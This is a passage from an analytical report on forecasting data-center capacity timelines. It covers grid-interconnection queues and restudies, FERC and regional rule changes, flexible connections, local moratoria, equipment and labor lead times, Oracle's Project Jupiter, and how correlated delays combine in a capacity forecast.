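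Each connection study depends on assumptions about the projects ahead in the queue. Suppose a substation has 500 MW to spare, and sites A, B and C request 400, 300 and 200 MW in that order. A fits, but B and C don't, so the utility plans a new line for them. If A then withdraws, B and C, which total 500 MW, no longer need the line, and the utility has to redo both studies.

A withdrawal can also make things worse for the projects that remain. If B and C had planned to split the cost of a $100 million line that C needs either way, B's withdrawal leaves C to pay the full amount. C may then withdraw too, which would force the utility to restudy the projects behind it in the queue.

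These restudies produce a long tail of delays. If a study takes six months and has a 50% chance of being repeated each time, the average total is 12 months, but one project in eight needs more than three rounds and spends over 18 months in study.

Withdrawals also cluster in certain months. US generators withdrew more than 750 GW of requests in 2025. Interconnection.fyi counts 93 GW in March, 87 GW in each of April and July, and more than 100 GW in December. It attributes this clustering largely to decision deadlines in different power markets. Withdrawals of data center requests could cluster too as grid operators introduce similar deadlines for data centers.

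Even without restudies, waits grow quickly when a utility is nearly fully occupied. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and one team handles them in order, taking a random time over each. If *S* is the average time the team spends on one request and *u* is utilization, the share of time the team is busy, then:

average time in the system = S / (1 − u)

| Utilization | Average time if S is 3 months |
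|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6 months |
| 0.80 | 15 months |
| 0.90 | 30 months |
| 0.95 | 60 months |

Raising utilization from 0.80 to 0.95 adds only 19% to the workload but quadruples the average time. The times in this model are also skewed, with a P50 of about 42 months and a P80 of about 97 at a utilization of 0.95. Real utilities study several requests at once and can hire more engineers, so these numbers are illustrations, but they show why a modest rise in requests can cause a large rise in waits.

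The formula stops working when requests arrive faster than the utility can process them. Utilization then exceeds 1, and the formula gives a negative time. The actual wait keeps growing as the backlog builds. If developers request 20 GW a year and the utility can process 10 GW, the backlog after three years is 30 GW. A new request then has to wait three years, and one made a year later has to wait four.

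What eventually limits such a queue is that developers give up. Let λ be the capacity requested per year, μ the capacity the utility can process and θ the yearly rate at which waiting requests withdraw. If the utility works in order, the wait for a developer who stays settles at:

wait = ln(λ / μ) / θ

If developers request 20 GW a year, the utility processes 10 GW a year, and waiting projects withdraw at a rate of one third a year, the wait is about 2.1 years. If speculative developers request another 20 GW a year and withdraw at the same rate, the wait doubles to 4.2 years. Without those extra requests, rules that double the withdrawal rate for all developers cut the wait to about one year. Fees and deadlines can therefore shorten the wait for serious projects even if the utility works no faster.

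### Texas, PJM, Dominion and Britain

ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, had 63 GW of large-load requests at the end of 2024, 226 GW in November 2025 and over 410 GW in April 2026. The latest total is almost five times the state's 2023 demand record of about 85 GW and exceeds the 372 GW in SynMax's database of US data center campuses, although ERCOT's total includes other kinds of customers. Most of these requests can't be for sites that developers will build in the next few years, so dividing 410 GW by the amount ERCOT connects each year would greatly overstate the wait for a serious project.

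Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, is meant to remove weak requests for grid connections. It generally applies to new loads of 75 MW or more. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. Grid operators can require large loads that connect after 2025 to reduce their demand during emergencies.

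Requests kept growing after the law passed. For a 1 GW campus, the minimum study fee is $100 per megawatt, which is trivial next to the cost of the chips. The requirements on land and disclosure should deter more speculation than the fee does, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that the law has already cleared speculative requests from the queue.

PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. It has no queue for large loads, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). Utilities handle the requests and tell PJM how much demand to add to its forecast. For projects expected in the next few years, PJM looks for firm commitments, such as a contract for electric service or construction. It treats later projects as less certain. Utilities must now also ask customers whether they have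 made duplicate requests elsewhere.

These forecasts can change quickly. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites a PJM forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of the increase from data centers. ComEd, the utility for the Chicago area, told PJM to expect 11 GW of additional large-load demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had submitted a year earlier. AES Ohio expects 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak, and every site in that total depends on this one fairly small utility.

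The largest cluster is in northern Virginia, much of it in the territory of the utility Dominion Energy. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that new sites needing more than 100 MW could wait up to seven years for Dominion to connect them. That was a worst case for new requests, so it is a poor guide to the wait for a site that already has an agreement. The concentration also creates operating problems. On July 22, 2026, nearly 3.9 GW of data centers in PJM switched to their own generators at once after a routine grid disturbance, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). The event was the largest of its kind in PJM's history and disturbed voltages in Dominion's area. PJM has proposed rules that would require data centers to stay connected through such disturbances. The rules could delay a site whose power equipment can't comply, along with other sites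 that use the same design.

Roadnight Taylor's study gives a range of three to eight years for a grid connection in Britain, which is enough for a rough estimate of the distribution. If 10% of connections take less than three years, 10% take more than eight and the waits follow a lognormal distribution, the P50 is 4.9 years and the P80 is 6.8 years. The two 10% figures are assumptions, because the study doesn't report what share of connections the range covers.

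| Place | Best starting point for a forecast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | The stage of the individual request | The queue is mostly speculative |
| PJM outside Dominion | Whether the utility has a firm commitment | No public queue to compare sites |
| Dominion | Up to seven years for a large new request | A 2024 figure, and a worst case |
| Britain | P50 of about 5 years, P80 of about 7 | Rests on how the range is interpreted |

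### The federal rulemaking

On October 23, 2025, the US Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads, defined as those above 20 MW. FERC asked for comments on whether sites that agree to reduce their demand when necessary should be studied faster, perhaps within 60 days.

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators, including PJM, to justify their existing rules or propose new ones, rather than issuing a national rule. Wilson and Li (2026) explain in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* that the orders raised the threshold to 50 MW and called for studies of 60 to 90 days, proof that projects are ready, and financial commitments that grow as a request advances. The six regions serve nearly two-thirds of US electricity demand. ERCOT isn't among them, because most of the Texas grid lies outside FERC's authority.

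PJM had a separate plan to interrupt large loads that didn't bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of it on October 9, partly because it intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

Regional grid operators responded to FERC's June orders in mid-November. PJM proposed to study generators and large loads together in one year instead of two (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026). Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own generation, and clearer costs (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). MISO, which covers much of the Midwest, proposed a nonrefundable application fee of $250,000 and would make developers pay for upgrades even if they never build the site (Gayed, *Six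 Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, 2026). The upgrade charge should deter speculation far more than the fee, because upgrades can cost many times as much.

Miller (2026), writing for an association of corporate energy buyers in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that PJM's combined process would slow down both new generation and customer connections. That could happen if a generator's withdrawal forced engineers to restudy nearby data centers. To limit this, PJM would require money and evidence of readiness earlier, so that weak projects leave before the detailed work begins. It won't be clear which effect is larger until the process has run for a few years.

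None of this justifies shortening forecasts for sites due in 2027. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. A request that entered the new process that summer would finish its study in mid-2028 and might still have to wait for upgrades. FERC also said it didn't intend to disrupt existing agreements, so sites that already have one should see little change. Wilson and Li expect a limited immediate effect and shorter queues only in the long term.

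### How flexible connections shorten the wait

With ordinary *firm* service, the utility plans to meet the customer's full demand even in the hours of the year when the grid is most strained. A customer with a *flexible connection* agrees to use less power from the grid in some of those hours, so it may be able to connect before the utility finishes the upgrades, or without them.

Suppose a line can carry 900 MW. Existing demand peaks at 850 MW but exceeds 700 MW in only 100 hours a year. A new 200 MW data center would overload the line by 150 MW at the peak, so firm service requires an upgrade. If the site can cut its use by up to 150 MW during those 100 hours, the line is already big enough. The site would give up less than 1% of its yearly electricity.

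This example also helps reconcile two accounts of the shortage. Gillett argues that the United States has enough electricity and that the difficulty is connecting data centers and power plants to the grid. PJM says new generation and transmission are both arriving too slowly. Both can be right if the grid has spare power in most hours but not at the peak.

PJM has three such services. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026), FERC first ordered them for *co-located* loads (data centers that connect to the grid through a power plant's connection) and set some of the services' terms in June 2026. PJM's November proposal would open the services to other large loads.

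- Interim service. The site receives interruptible power until the upgrades for firm service are complete. Without it, a large data center would probably have to wait for all the necessary upgrades, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.
- Firm contract demand. The site reserves a fixed amount of grid power and supplies the rest itself. A 500 MW campus with 300 MW of its own generation could reserve 200 MW, and PJM would have no duty to deliver more.
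- Non-firm contract demand. The site pays for grid power as it uses it. According to Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers*, PJM has no duty to serve it when the grid has no spare capacity.

The time flexible service saves depends on what else is unfinished. In the earlier example, firm service arrived in month 39. If flexible service needs only a local substation, which takes 12 months after the agreement, power could arrive in month 21, 18 months earlier. But the building isn't ready until month 33, so the site opens only 6 months earlier.

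Under PJM's proposal, according to Gayed, customers on the faster services would have to cut their power use within five minutes of an order. The first failure would suspend the service for 120 days, and a second would end it. One suspension would cancel about two-thirds of the six months gained in the example. Operators therefore need software that can pause work quickly, or backup batteries and generators, which have their own waiting times.

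Four other regions proposed to interrupt non-firm customers when the wholesale electricity price reaches a set level. Gayed, who writes for investors and takes the figures from a law firm's analysis, gives these levels:

| Region | Price that triggers a reduction |
|---|---|
| Southwest Power Pool (central states) | $25 per MWh |
| MISO (much of the Midwest) | $100 per MWh |
| New York | $200 per MWh |
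| New England | $250 per MWh |

Within one region, a lower trigger means more interruptions. Comparing interruptions across regions also requires each region's price records, since a price that is unusual in one may be common in another. FERC hasn't approved these proposals, so a forecaster shouldn't yet assume that any site will receive service on these terms.

When power is short, flexible service will let some sites open on time but run below capacity, instead of opening late. PJM's independent market monitor had wanted a queue to hold large loads back until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them, but FERC denied its complaint, according to RTO Insider. A forecast of computing power should count sites with flexible service from the date they open and subtract the hours they are expected to lose.

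### Local opposition and moratoria

After a utility approves a project, the developer still needs permission to build from the county or city, which controls zoning. A *moratorium*, a temporary ban on new approvals, can stop every unpermitted project in an area. Opposition also affects state politics. Energy Central reports that the Texas governor has outlined a plan to rein in data center companies. A law based on that plan could affect the whole state at once.

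In 2021, Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin, mainly because grid capacity was limited, and it kept the restriction for several years. The lost projects weren't just speculative, since developers wanted to build there and had customers. But data centers' share of Irish electricity use still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office, partly because sites with earlier contracts continued to expand. A ban may therefore have little effect on capacity for the first few years.

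Other cases, such as Maine's vetoed ban and the developers who moved to friendlier counties, suggest that many bans push projects elsewhere or affect capacity that nobody was about to build. Tucson's city council refused in August 2025 to annex the site of a large campus called Project Blue. The developer kept the land, changed the cooling system to avoid the city's water and won state approval in December for a power agreement with the same utility.

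Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that local bans had little effect, but they looked mainly at capacity due in 2026, most of which already had its permits. Their evidence is therefore strong for the next year but weak for 2028, because many sites planned for then still need approval. Even a successful move into another utility's territory can take years, because the developer must request a new connection. Project Blue avoided this by staying on the same land.

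Water is a common reason for opposition, but a dry location is a poor predictor of whether a data center will open. According to Energy Central, about two-thirds of 809 planned data centers are in some of the driest parts of the United States, roughly the same share as for existing ones. Developers have evidently managed to build in such places before.

A forecaster can treat a moratorium as a single event that affects a whole group of sites. Suppose a county has 3 GW of planned data centers, of which 1 GW already has permits, and there is a 15% chance that the county imposes a 12-month pause on the rest. Then there is a 15% chance that all 2 GW without permits is a year late, and an 85% chance that the pause doesn't happen. Adding the average delay of 1.8 months to each site without a permit would be misleading, because it matches neither outcome.

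### Which projects wait together

Each cause of delay affects a different group of projects.

| Cause | Projects it can delay together | Likely exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| One late substation or line | Every site that needs it | Sites with flexible service |
| A withdrawal that forces a restudy | Later requests in the same study | Sites that can use the freed capacity |
| Too few engineers at a utility | Its requests without a finished study | Sites with a signed agreement |
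| Too little generation | New firm customers across a grid region | Sites with enough power of their own |
| New federal connection rules | New requests in the six regions | Texas, and sites with existing agreements |
| A local moratorium | Sites in the area without permits | Sites with permits |
| A state law | Sites across the state that it covers | Sites that the law exempts |

The first cause can make delays almost perfectly dependent. Suppose five 200 MW sites are ready except for a new line they all need, and the utility has a 60% chance of finishing it by month 36. The expected capacity at that point is 600 MW, but the actual capacity will be either 1,000 MW or zero, with a 40% chance of zero. If each site had its own line with the same chance of being finished, and the delays were independent, the chance that no site would open by then would be about 1%.

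A setback at one site can also shorten the wait at its neighbors, so it is a mistake to assume that all sites in a region are always late together. When A withdrew from the substation in the earlier example, B and C no longer had to wait for a new line. A moratorium in one county can similarly help a project in the next by driving away its competitors, or hurt it if those competitors move in and join the same queue.

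A useful project list records the utility, substation, required network upgrades and permitting authority for each site, because company names and state borders are often poor guides to which projects share a bottleneck. Two Microsoft sites may depend on different utilities, and one of them may need the same power line as a Meta site. If the substation is unknown, it is reasonable to start by grouping sites served by the same utility in the same county.

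## Estimating the wait for equipment, on-site power and labor

Data centers in different states, served by different utilities, can be waiting for equipment from the same factory. A few manufacturers make most of the large gas turbines and AI chips, and new buyers of some electrical equipment wait years for delivery. But many developers order equipment long before they break ground, so published wait times may not affect when their data centers open.

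### Transformers and switchgear

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity. At a large campus, *power transformers* in the substation lower the voltage of the transmission line, and smaller pad-mounted transformers beside the buildings lower it again. *Switchgear* contains the breakers that route power around the site and cut it off after a fault. A power plant needs a *generator step-up transformer*, which raises the voltage so the grid can carry the power.

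The most widely quoted waits are 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers. Power Magazine credits both to a survey by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives the average for generator step-up transformers as 143.4 weeks.

| Equipment | Average lead time, early 2025 | Average lead time, second quarter of 2025 |
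|---|---|---|
| Generator step-up transformers | 148 weeks | 143 weeks |
| Power transformers | 138 weeks | 128 weeks |
| Switchgear | 47 weeks | 44 weeks |
| Pad-mounted transformers (three-phase) | 30 weeks | 46 weeks |

A site that only connects to the grid doesn't need a generator step-up transformer, so the longest wait in the table doesn't apply to it. Pad-mounted transformers deserve more attention than they get, because their lead time rose by 16 weeks in one quarter and Wood Mackenzie links demand from data centers mainly to these smaller transformers, switchgear and wire.

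More recent estimates for power transformers range from one year to four. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 for the largest. Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*, gives well above 24 months for large units in most major markets, compared with 7 to 14 before the pandemic, and 36 to 48 for some specialized units. pv magazine (2026) cites PwC analysts who estimate a wait of up to four years. These estimates cover different sizes and countries, so they conflict less than they seem to. The 128-week figure, about 29 months, is still a reasonable starting point for a large unit in the United States, and four years is close to the worst case.

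About 80% of US power transformers are imported, and only one US company, AK Steel, makes the special steel for their cores, according to *Transformer troubles* by Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske. The scarcest part may be the bushings (a type of insulated connector) for tap changers, which adjust a transformer's voltage. Knuhtsen and colleagues report quotes of three to five years for the bushings for the German company Reinhausen's tap changers. The average wait for a whole transformer is shorter, possibly because manufacturers stocked the part in advance or because the quotes apply only to new orders for the largest units.

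Transformer supply is growing, but new factories take two to three years to build. Hitachi Energy announced a plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. Rystad expects the industry to add nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of transformer manufacturing capacity worldwide in 2026. One GVA of transformers can carry roughly 1 GW, but a data center's power passes through several transformers in turn, so 200 GVA would serve far less than 200 GW of data centers.

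Switchgear output can expand faster. GE Vernova (2026), which makes both grid equipment and turbines, shipped about 9,000 air-insulated switchgear units in 2025 and planned about 10,500 for 2026. Part of the increase comes from adding shifts and robots at existing factories. *Making the connection* lists switchgear as in surplus in one passage and in deficit in another, so the 44-week lead time it reports is a better guide than either label.

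### Gas turbines

A developer that can't get enough grid power in time can build *on-site power*, generation at the data center to supplement or replace a grid connection. Gas turbines, which burn natural gas to spin a generator, are a common choice. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the large ones.

GE Vernova's order book almost doubled between the autumn of 2025 and the middle of 2026. The company had 62 GW of turbines under contract before the fourth quarter of 2025, 83 GW after it, 100 GW in the first quarter of 2026 and 116 GW in the second. In its third-quarter results, it raised its forecast for the end of 2026 from 125 GW to at least 130 GW, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

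At its current output of 20 GW a year, GE Vernova would need almost six years to make 116 GW, but it plans to increase output to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If it makes 10 GW in the second half of 2026, 22 GW in 2027 and 27 GW in 2029, its total output from mid-2026 through 2030 will be 113 GW. That is consistent with its statement that it is mostly sold out through 2030.

The real queue could be longer or shorter. GE Vernova shipped 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of 12 GW a year, so the 20 GW seems to be what its factories can now make, not what customers yet receive. But 63 GW of the 116 GW were *slot reservations*, which hold a place in the production schedule before the customer places a firm order. If customers gave up a quarter of that reserved capacity, they would free almost 16 GW, or more than nine months of output at 20 GW a year.

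Smaller turbines aren't an easy way around the queue. In the second quarter, GE Vernova's orders were about four times its shipments for both heavy-duty turbines (52 ordered, 13 shipped) and the smaller *aeroderivative* ones, which are based on jet engines (61 ordered, 16 shipped).

Siemens Energy also had a record financial year and almost doubled its free cash flow before tax to €8.8 billion, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026). Mitsubishi is upgrading its turbine factories to meet demand from AI data centers, ServerNews reports. A forecast for a site that uses either company's turbines has to start from the slot in its contract, because neither fact gives a delivery date. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of US turbine orders, so a buyer who can't get a slot from the three largest companies has at least one other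 option.

### AI chips, memory and packaging

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of *high-bandwidth memory*, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Taiwan's TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia and most of its competitors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the memory. TSMC also does most of the *advanced packaging*, which joins the processor and memory.

The number of finished chips is limited by whichever is scarcest: processors, memory or packaging. If factories can make enough processors for 120,000 chips a month, enough memory for 100,000 and enough packaging for 80,000, the output is 80,000, and expanding memory production would not raise it. New chip factories take years to build, so existing plants largely determine next year's supply. Computing power can still grow faster than the number of chips because newer chips are more powerful. Each of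 Abilene's Blackwell chips, for example, equals about 2.5 H100s.

Chip companies rarely publish their order queue by delivery year the way GE Vernova does for turbines. Large buyers negotiate their share of chips in advance, so the owner's purchase commitments are the best evidence of a particular site's supply.

A chip shortage limits a cloud company's total capacity more than it delays any particular site, because the company can often send a shipment of chips to whichever of its buildings is ready first. Transformers are harder to redirect because manufacturers build many of them to a utility's own specifications.

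A new chip design can delay the buildings meant to house it. Core Scientific was converting a site in Denton, Texas, for the cloud company CoreWeave and planned to begin delivering capacity by mid-2025. It later said the work was delayed partly because changes to Nvidia's GB200 system forced it to redesign the building's infrastructure. Permits and bad weather also delayed the work, so the share caused by the chips is unknown. But any other developer designing for the GB200 might have had to make similar changes at the same time.

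### From a quoted lead time to a delay

A lead time tells a new buyer how long to wait. It becomes a delay only if the equipment arrives after the site needs it:

delay = max(0, order date + quoted lead time + supplier's lateness − date needed)

If the buyer has reserved a factory slot, the slot's delivery date replaces the order date and the quoted lead time.

Suppose construction starts in month 0 and the site needs a power transformer in month 18. The quoted lead time is 128 weeks, or 29.5 months. The supplier has delivered half its past orders on time, 20% two months late, 20% four months late and 10% ten months late.

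| What the developer did | P50 delay | P80 delay | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved a slot for delivery in month 15 | 0 | 1 month | 0.9 months |
| Ordered 12 months before construction | 0 | 3.5 months | 2 months |
| Ordered at the start of construction | 11.5 months | 15.5 months | 13.7 months |
| Unknown, with a 60% chance of the early order and 40% of the late one | 3.5 months | 11.5 months | 6.7 months |

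The quoted lead time is the same in every row except the first, where the slot replaces it. Finding out when the developer ordered is therefore more useful than refining the industry average. Evidence of an order can appear in permit files, company accounts or supplier announcements. Without such evidence, the forecaster can mix the distributions for early and late orders, as in the last row.

These delays apply only to the transformer, and they don't affect the opening date if the building is finished even later. Temporary equipment can also prevent a delay, as it did at Abilene's substation. Past overruns already include ordinary late deliveries, so a forecaster who starts from them should add only unusual waits, such as the wait for a transformer that nobody has ordered.

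Changes in lead times also affect capacity much later than news reports suggest. A transformer ordered at the end of June 2025 with a 128-week wait arrives in December 2027. Longer quoted waits in late 2026 could therefore delay sites due in 2029, but would have little effect on capacity due in 2027, most of which depends on earlier orders.

### Electricians and other trades

Projects also need workers to install the equipment. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that shortages of skilled labor and equipment threaten even prominent projects backed by large technology companies. Workers can travel, so a labor shortage at one campus can spread to another hundreds of miles away. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that companies building at Abilene have paid inflated wages and provided housing on site.

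Forecasters can roughly estimate the delay from just the amount of work and the size of the crew. Suppose wiring a campus takes 24,000 electrician-months and the plan assumes 2,000 electricians for 12 months. If the contractor can hire only 1,500, the work takes 16 months. If a second campus offers higher pay and hires away 300 of those at the outset, the work takes 20 months. Losing these 300 adds four months, as much as the initial shortfall of 500, because each lost worker adds more time when the crew is smaller.

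Some of the work can move to factories, as it did with the electrical modules at Abilene. But building modules also takes skilled workers, and transformer manufacturers told Wood Mackenzie that a shortage of technical workers was limiting their output.

Installation can take longer than the equipment delay that precedes it, as a site in New Jersey illustrates. The developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW to the cloud company Nebius within four months of March 2025. Late suppliers added two months. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the full 50 MW took 10 or 11 months, and attribute the rest of the delay mainly to installation and testing. But some chillers were still missing in mid-December, so late equipment may have added more than the two months DataOne acknowledged. The build was fast by industry standards, despite an overrun of more than 150%.

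### How suppliers tie distant projects together

Two sites that buy transformers from the same factory are more likely to be late together than two that buy from different factories. Suppose a factory has a 10% chance of a stoppage that delays all its customers, and each order also has a 10% chance of being late for an unrelated reason. Each site then has a 19% chance of a late transformer.

Buying from two factories reduces the dependence but may not remove it, because both could use the same core steel or Reinhausen parts. The table's middle row assumes that a shared parts supplier accounts for about half of each factory's stoppage risk.

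| Where two sites buy their transformers | Chance that both are late | Pairwise correlation ρ |
|---|---|---|
| The same factory | 11% | 0.47 |
| Different factories with the same parts supplier | 7% | 0.22 |
| Factories with nothing in common | 4% | 0 |

Reliance on Chinese imports can also link delays across sites. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Chinese manufacturers are quietly easing shortages of high-voltage equipment, that some US cloud companies buy from them directly, and that xAI probably uses transformers or breakers from the Chinese company Sieyuan. These imports normally shorten each site's wait, but a new tariff or import ban could affect every site that relies on them at once. A US law passed in 2025 already limits Chinese equipment in projects that claim clean-energy tax credits, according to Wood Mackenzie. Those limits affect solar farms and batteries more than data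 center buildings.

Competition for factory slots can also shorten one project's delay while lengthening others. Suppose a factory makes 10 transformers a month and has 300 on order. A large buyer with the last 20 places pays to move to the front. Its transformers arrive 28 months earlier, and each of the other 280 arrives two months later. Because the factory's output hasn't changed, the 20 × 28 = 560 transformer-months of waiting that the buyer avoids equal the 280 × 2 = 560 added to the other orders.

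Real buyers rarely jump the queue this openly. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, they usually prepay to hold slots, and deposits of 10–15% are now standard for on-site power systems. Companies with less cash end up further back. If a buyer cancels, the manufacturer gives the slot to the next customer, which can shorten the wait at another site.

A forecaster who assumes short waits for the largest cloud companies should therefore assume longer waits for other buyers. The effect on total AI capacity depends on which buyers lose production slots. Only about 20% of the demand for GE Vernova's turbines comes from data centers, so AI companies could get more turbines by outbidding electric utilities even if factory output stayed the same. But some of those utilities need the turbines to supply new data centers, so a longer wait for grid power could offset part of the gain.

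### Oracle's New Mexico campus

Project Jupiter is the Stargate campus that STACK Infrastructure is building for Oracle in southern New Mexico, with a planned demand of 2.45 GW. The project changed its power supply to avoid one obstacle and then ran into another. Most of the dates through June come from Knuhtsen and colleagues' account of the public filings.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The pipeline company Transwestern agrees to supply gas from August 15, 2026 |
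| November 2025 | The state receives air permit applications for two gas-turbine plants |
| March 2026 | The state refuses to let the pipeline cross its land and postpones its decision on the air permits |
| April 2026 | Oracle withdraws the turbine applications and turns to fuel cells |
| May 2026 | FERC opens a full review of the pipeline and its possible routes |
| June 2026 | Oracle tells investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027 |
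| August 2026 | The pipeline's expected date moves to February 2027 |
| October 2026 | Oracle considers bringing in gas by truck |

Pollution limits were the first obstacle for the turbines. A plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year faces stricter federal rules, so the developers split the generation into two plants and asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The developers also hadn't secured all the turbines, and one application listed two models, "depending on availability for purchase".

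Oracle announced that it had applied to use Bloom Energy fuel cells in place of the turbines and diesel generators (Lopez, 2026, *Oracle changes power plan for Project Jupiter data center to lower emissions*). Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, which cuts the expected nitrogen oxides to about 37 tons a year. The change took the campus out of the turbine queue but left it dependent on the same pipeline.

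The pipeline is less than 18 miles long. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reported that the pipeline had been delayed to February 2027 after the state twice refused its route. Trucks could deliver gas sooner, an option described in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026). Oracle already trucks gas to a site near Salt Lake City, at about four times the price of pipeline gas, according to *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026).

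Trucks would suit a first phase better than the whole campus. The pipeline would carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day (one dekatherm is about 293 kilowatt-hours). If the fuel cells turn half of that energy into electricity, the pipeline would supply just enough gas for 2.45 GW. Replacing it with trucks that carry 500 dekatherms each would take 800 deliveries a day, but supplying 100 MW would take only about 33.

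As of October 19, the date of the latest public update, crews were working on the data center, but nobody had started building the power plant because the state had not yet decided on the plant's air permit (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). Fuel cells therefore hadn't removed the permit problem either.

SemiAnalysis moved its forecast for first power to 2029, two years later than Oracle's guidance. In July it put the likely delay at a year or two, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026). Both forecasts predate the February 2027 pipeline date and the reports about trucks, so 2029 may now be too pessimistic for a first phase. But the pipeline has already missed one contractual date, and an approved power plant would still take time to build.

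Suppose a forecaster gives the air permit a 60% chance of arriving by the end of January 2027 and gas a 70% chance of arriving in time by pipeline or truck. Suppose also that, if both are ready, the first fuel cells have a 50% chance of running by the end of June. The chance of meeting Oracle's date is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21%. Local groups oppose both the power plant and the pipeline, so the approvals may succeed or fail together, which could raise the chance to at most 30%. These inputs are judgments, but Oracle's date looks unlikely for any reasonable inputs. A P50 in 2028 is easier to defend than either company's date.

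Each version of the plan also ties the campus to a different set of projects.

| Power plan | Main shared bottlenecks |
|---|---|
| Gas turbines and a pipeline | Turbine factories, air permits and the pipeline |
| Fuel cells and a pipeline | Bloom's factories, air permits and the pipeline |
| Fuel cells and trucked gas | Bloom's factories, air permits, and trucks and gas-compression equipment |

When Oracle dropped the turbines, a forecaster should have moved Project Jupiter from the group of sites waiting for turbines to the group waiting for fuel cells, and kept it in the group that depends on new pipelines. If many other developers make the same switch, Bloom's customers could face a queue like GE Vernova's.

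## Combining delays that move together into one capacity forecast

Once each site has a delay distribution and a list of the bottlenecks it shares, the forecaster has to combine the sites into one total. The expected total is the sum of the sites' expected capacities, whether or not their delays are related. The chance of a very bad or very good year is harder to estimate and depends on how strongly the delays move together. The probabilities in the worked examples below are illustrations, not estimates.

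### Inside one project

Suppose a data center needs a building, a grid connection and a cooling system, and each has an 80% chance of being ready on time. If the three are independent, the probability that the site opens on time is 0.8³, or 51%. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 80%. Most sites are somewhere in between. For example, if there is a 10% chance of an electricians' strike that would delay all three, and the other causes of delay are independent, the probability is 0.9 × (0.8 / 0.9)³, or 63%.

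Shared causes of delay therefore make a single project more likely to open on time, if each part's own chance of being on time stays the same. A forecast that treats the parts as independent can be much too pessimistic when a project has many of them. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) multiplies the on-time chances of all the activities, after allowing for the time each can slip without holding up the rest, and finds almost no chance of finishing on time for two example projects. Some of that pessimism may come from the multiplication. If 300 activities are each 99% likely to be on time, multiplying gives only 5%, but the true chance could be far higher if the same few problems cause most of the delays.

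Correlation has a different effect on steps that follow one another, because their durations add up. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, simulated the construction of a house with and without a 90% correlation between related trades. Adding the correlation moved the P50 finish date only from February 25 to February 24, but it moved the P80 date from March 4 to March 9. When one step runs long or short, the correlated steps tend to as well, so very early and very late finishes both become more common.

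When steps run side by side, correlation also changes the average completion time. If two paths each take either 12 or 18 months with equal probability, each averages 15 months. The project must wait for the slower one, which takes 16.5 months on average if the paths are independent and 15 if they always take the same time. Hulett (2000), in *Project schedule risk analysis*, warns against using PERT, a planning method from the 1950s, on schedules with parallel paths, because PERT calculates the risk along one path and omits the chance that another finishes last.

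### Twenty projects with one shared condition

Suppose there are 20 projects of 0.5 GW, each with a 60% chance of opening on time, the share of capacity Goldman Sachs expects to open on time one year ahead. If the projects are independent, the number that open on time follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 12 projects (6 GW) and a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 2.2 projects (1.1 GW).

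Suppose instead that all 20 projects depend on a shared condition, such as the supply of electrical transformers. There is a 75% chance of a good year, in which each project has a 70% chance of opening on time, and a 25% chance of a bad year, in which each has a 30% chance. Each project's overall chance is still 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60%.

The variance now has two parts. Within either kind of year the projects are independent, so the variance is 20 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 4.2. The expected number is 14 in a good year and 6 in a bad one, and this difference adds 0.75 × (14 − 12)² + 0.25 × (6 − 12)² = 12. The total variance is 16.2, so the standard deviation is about 4 projects, or 2 GW.

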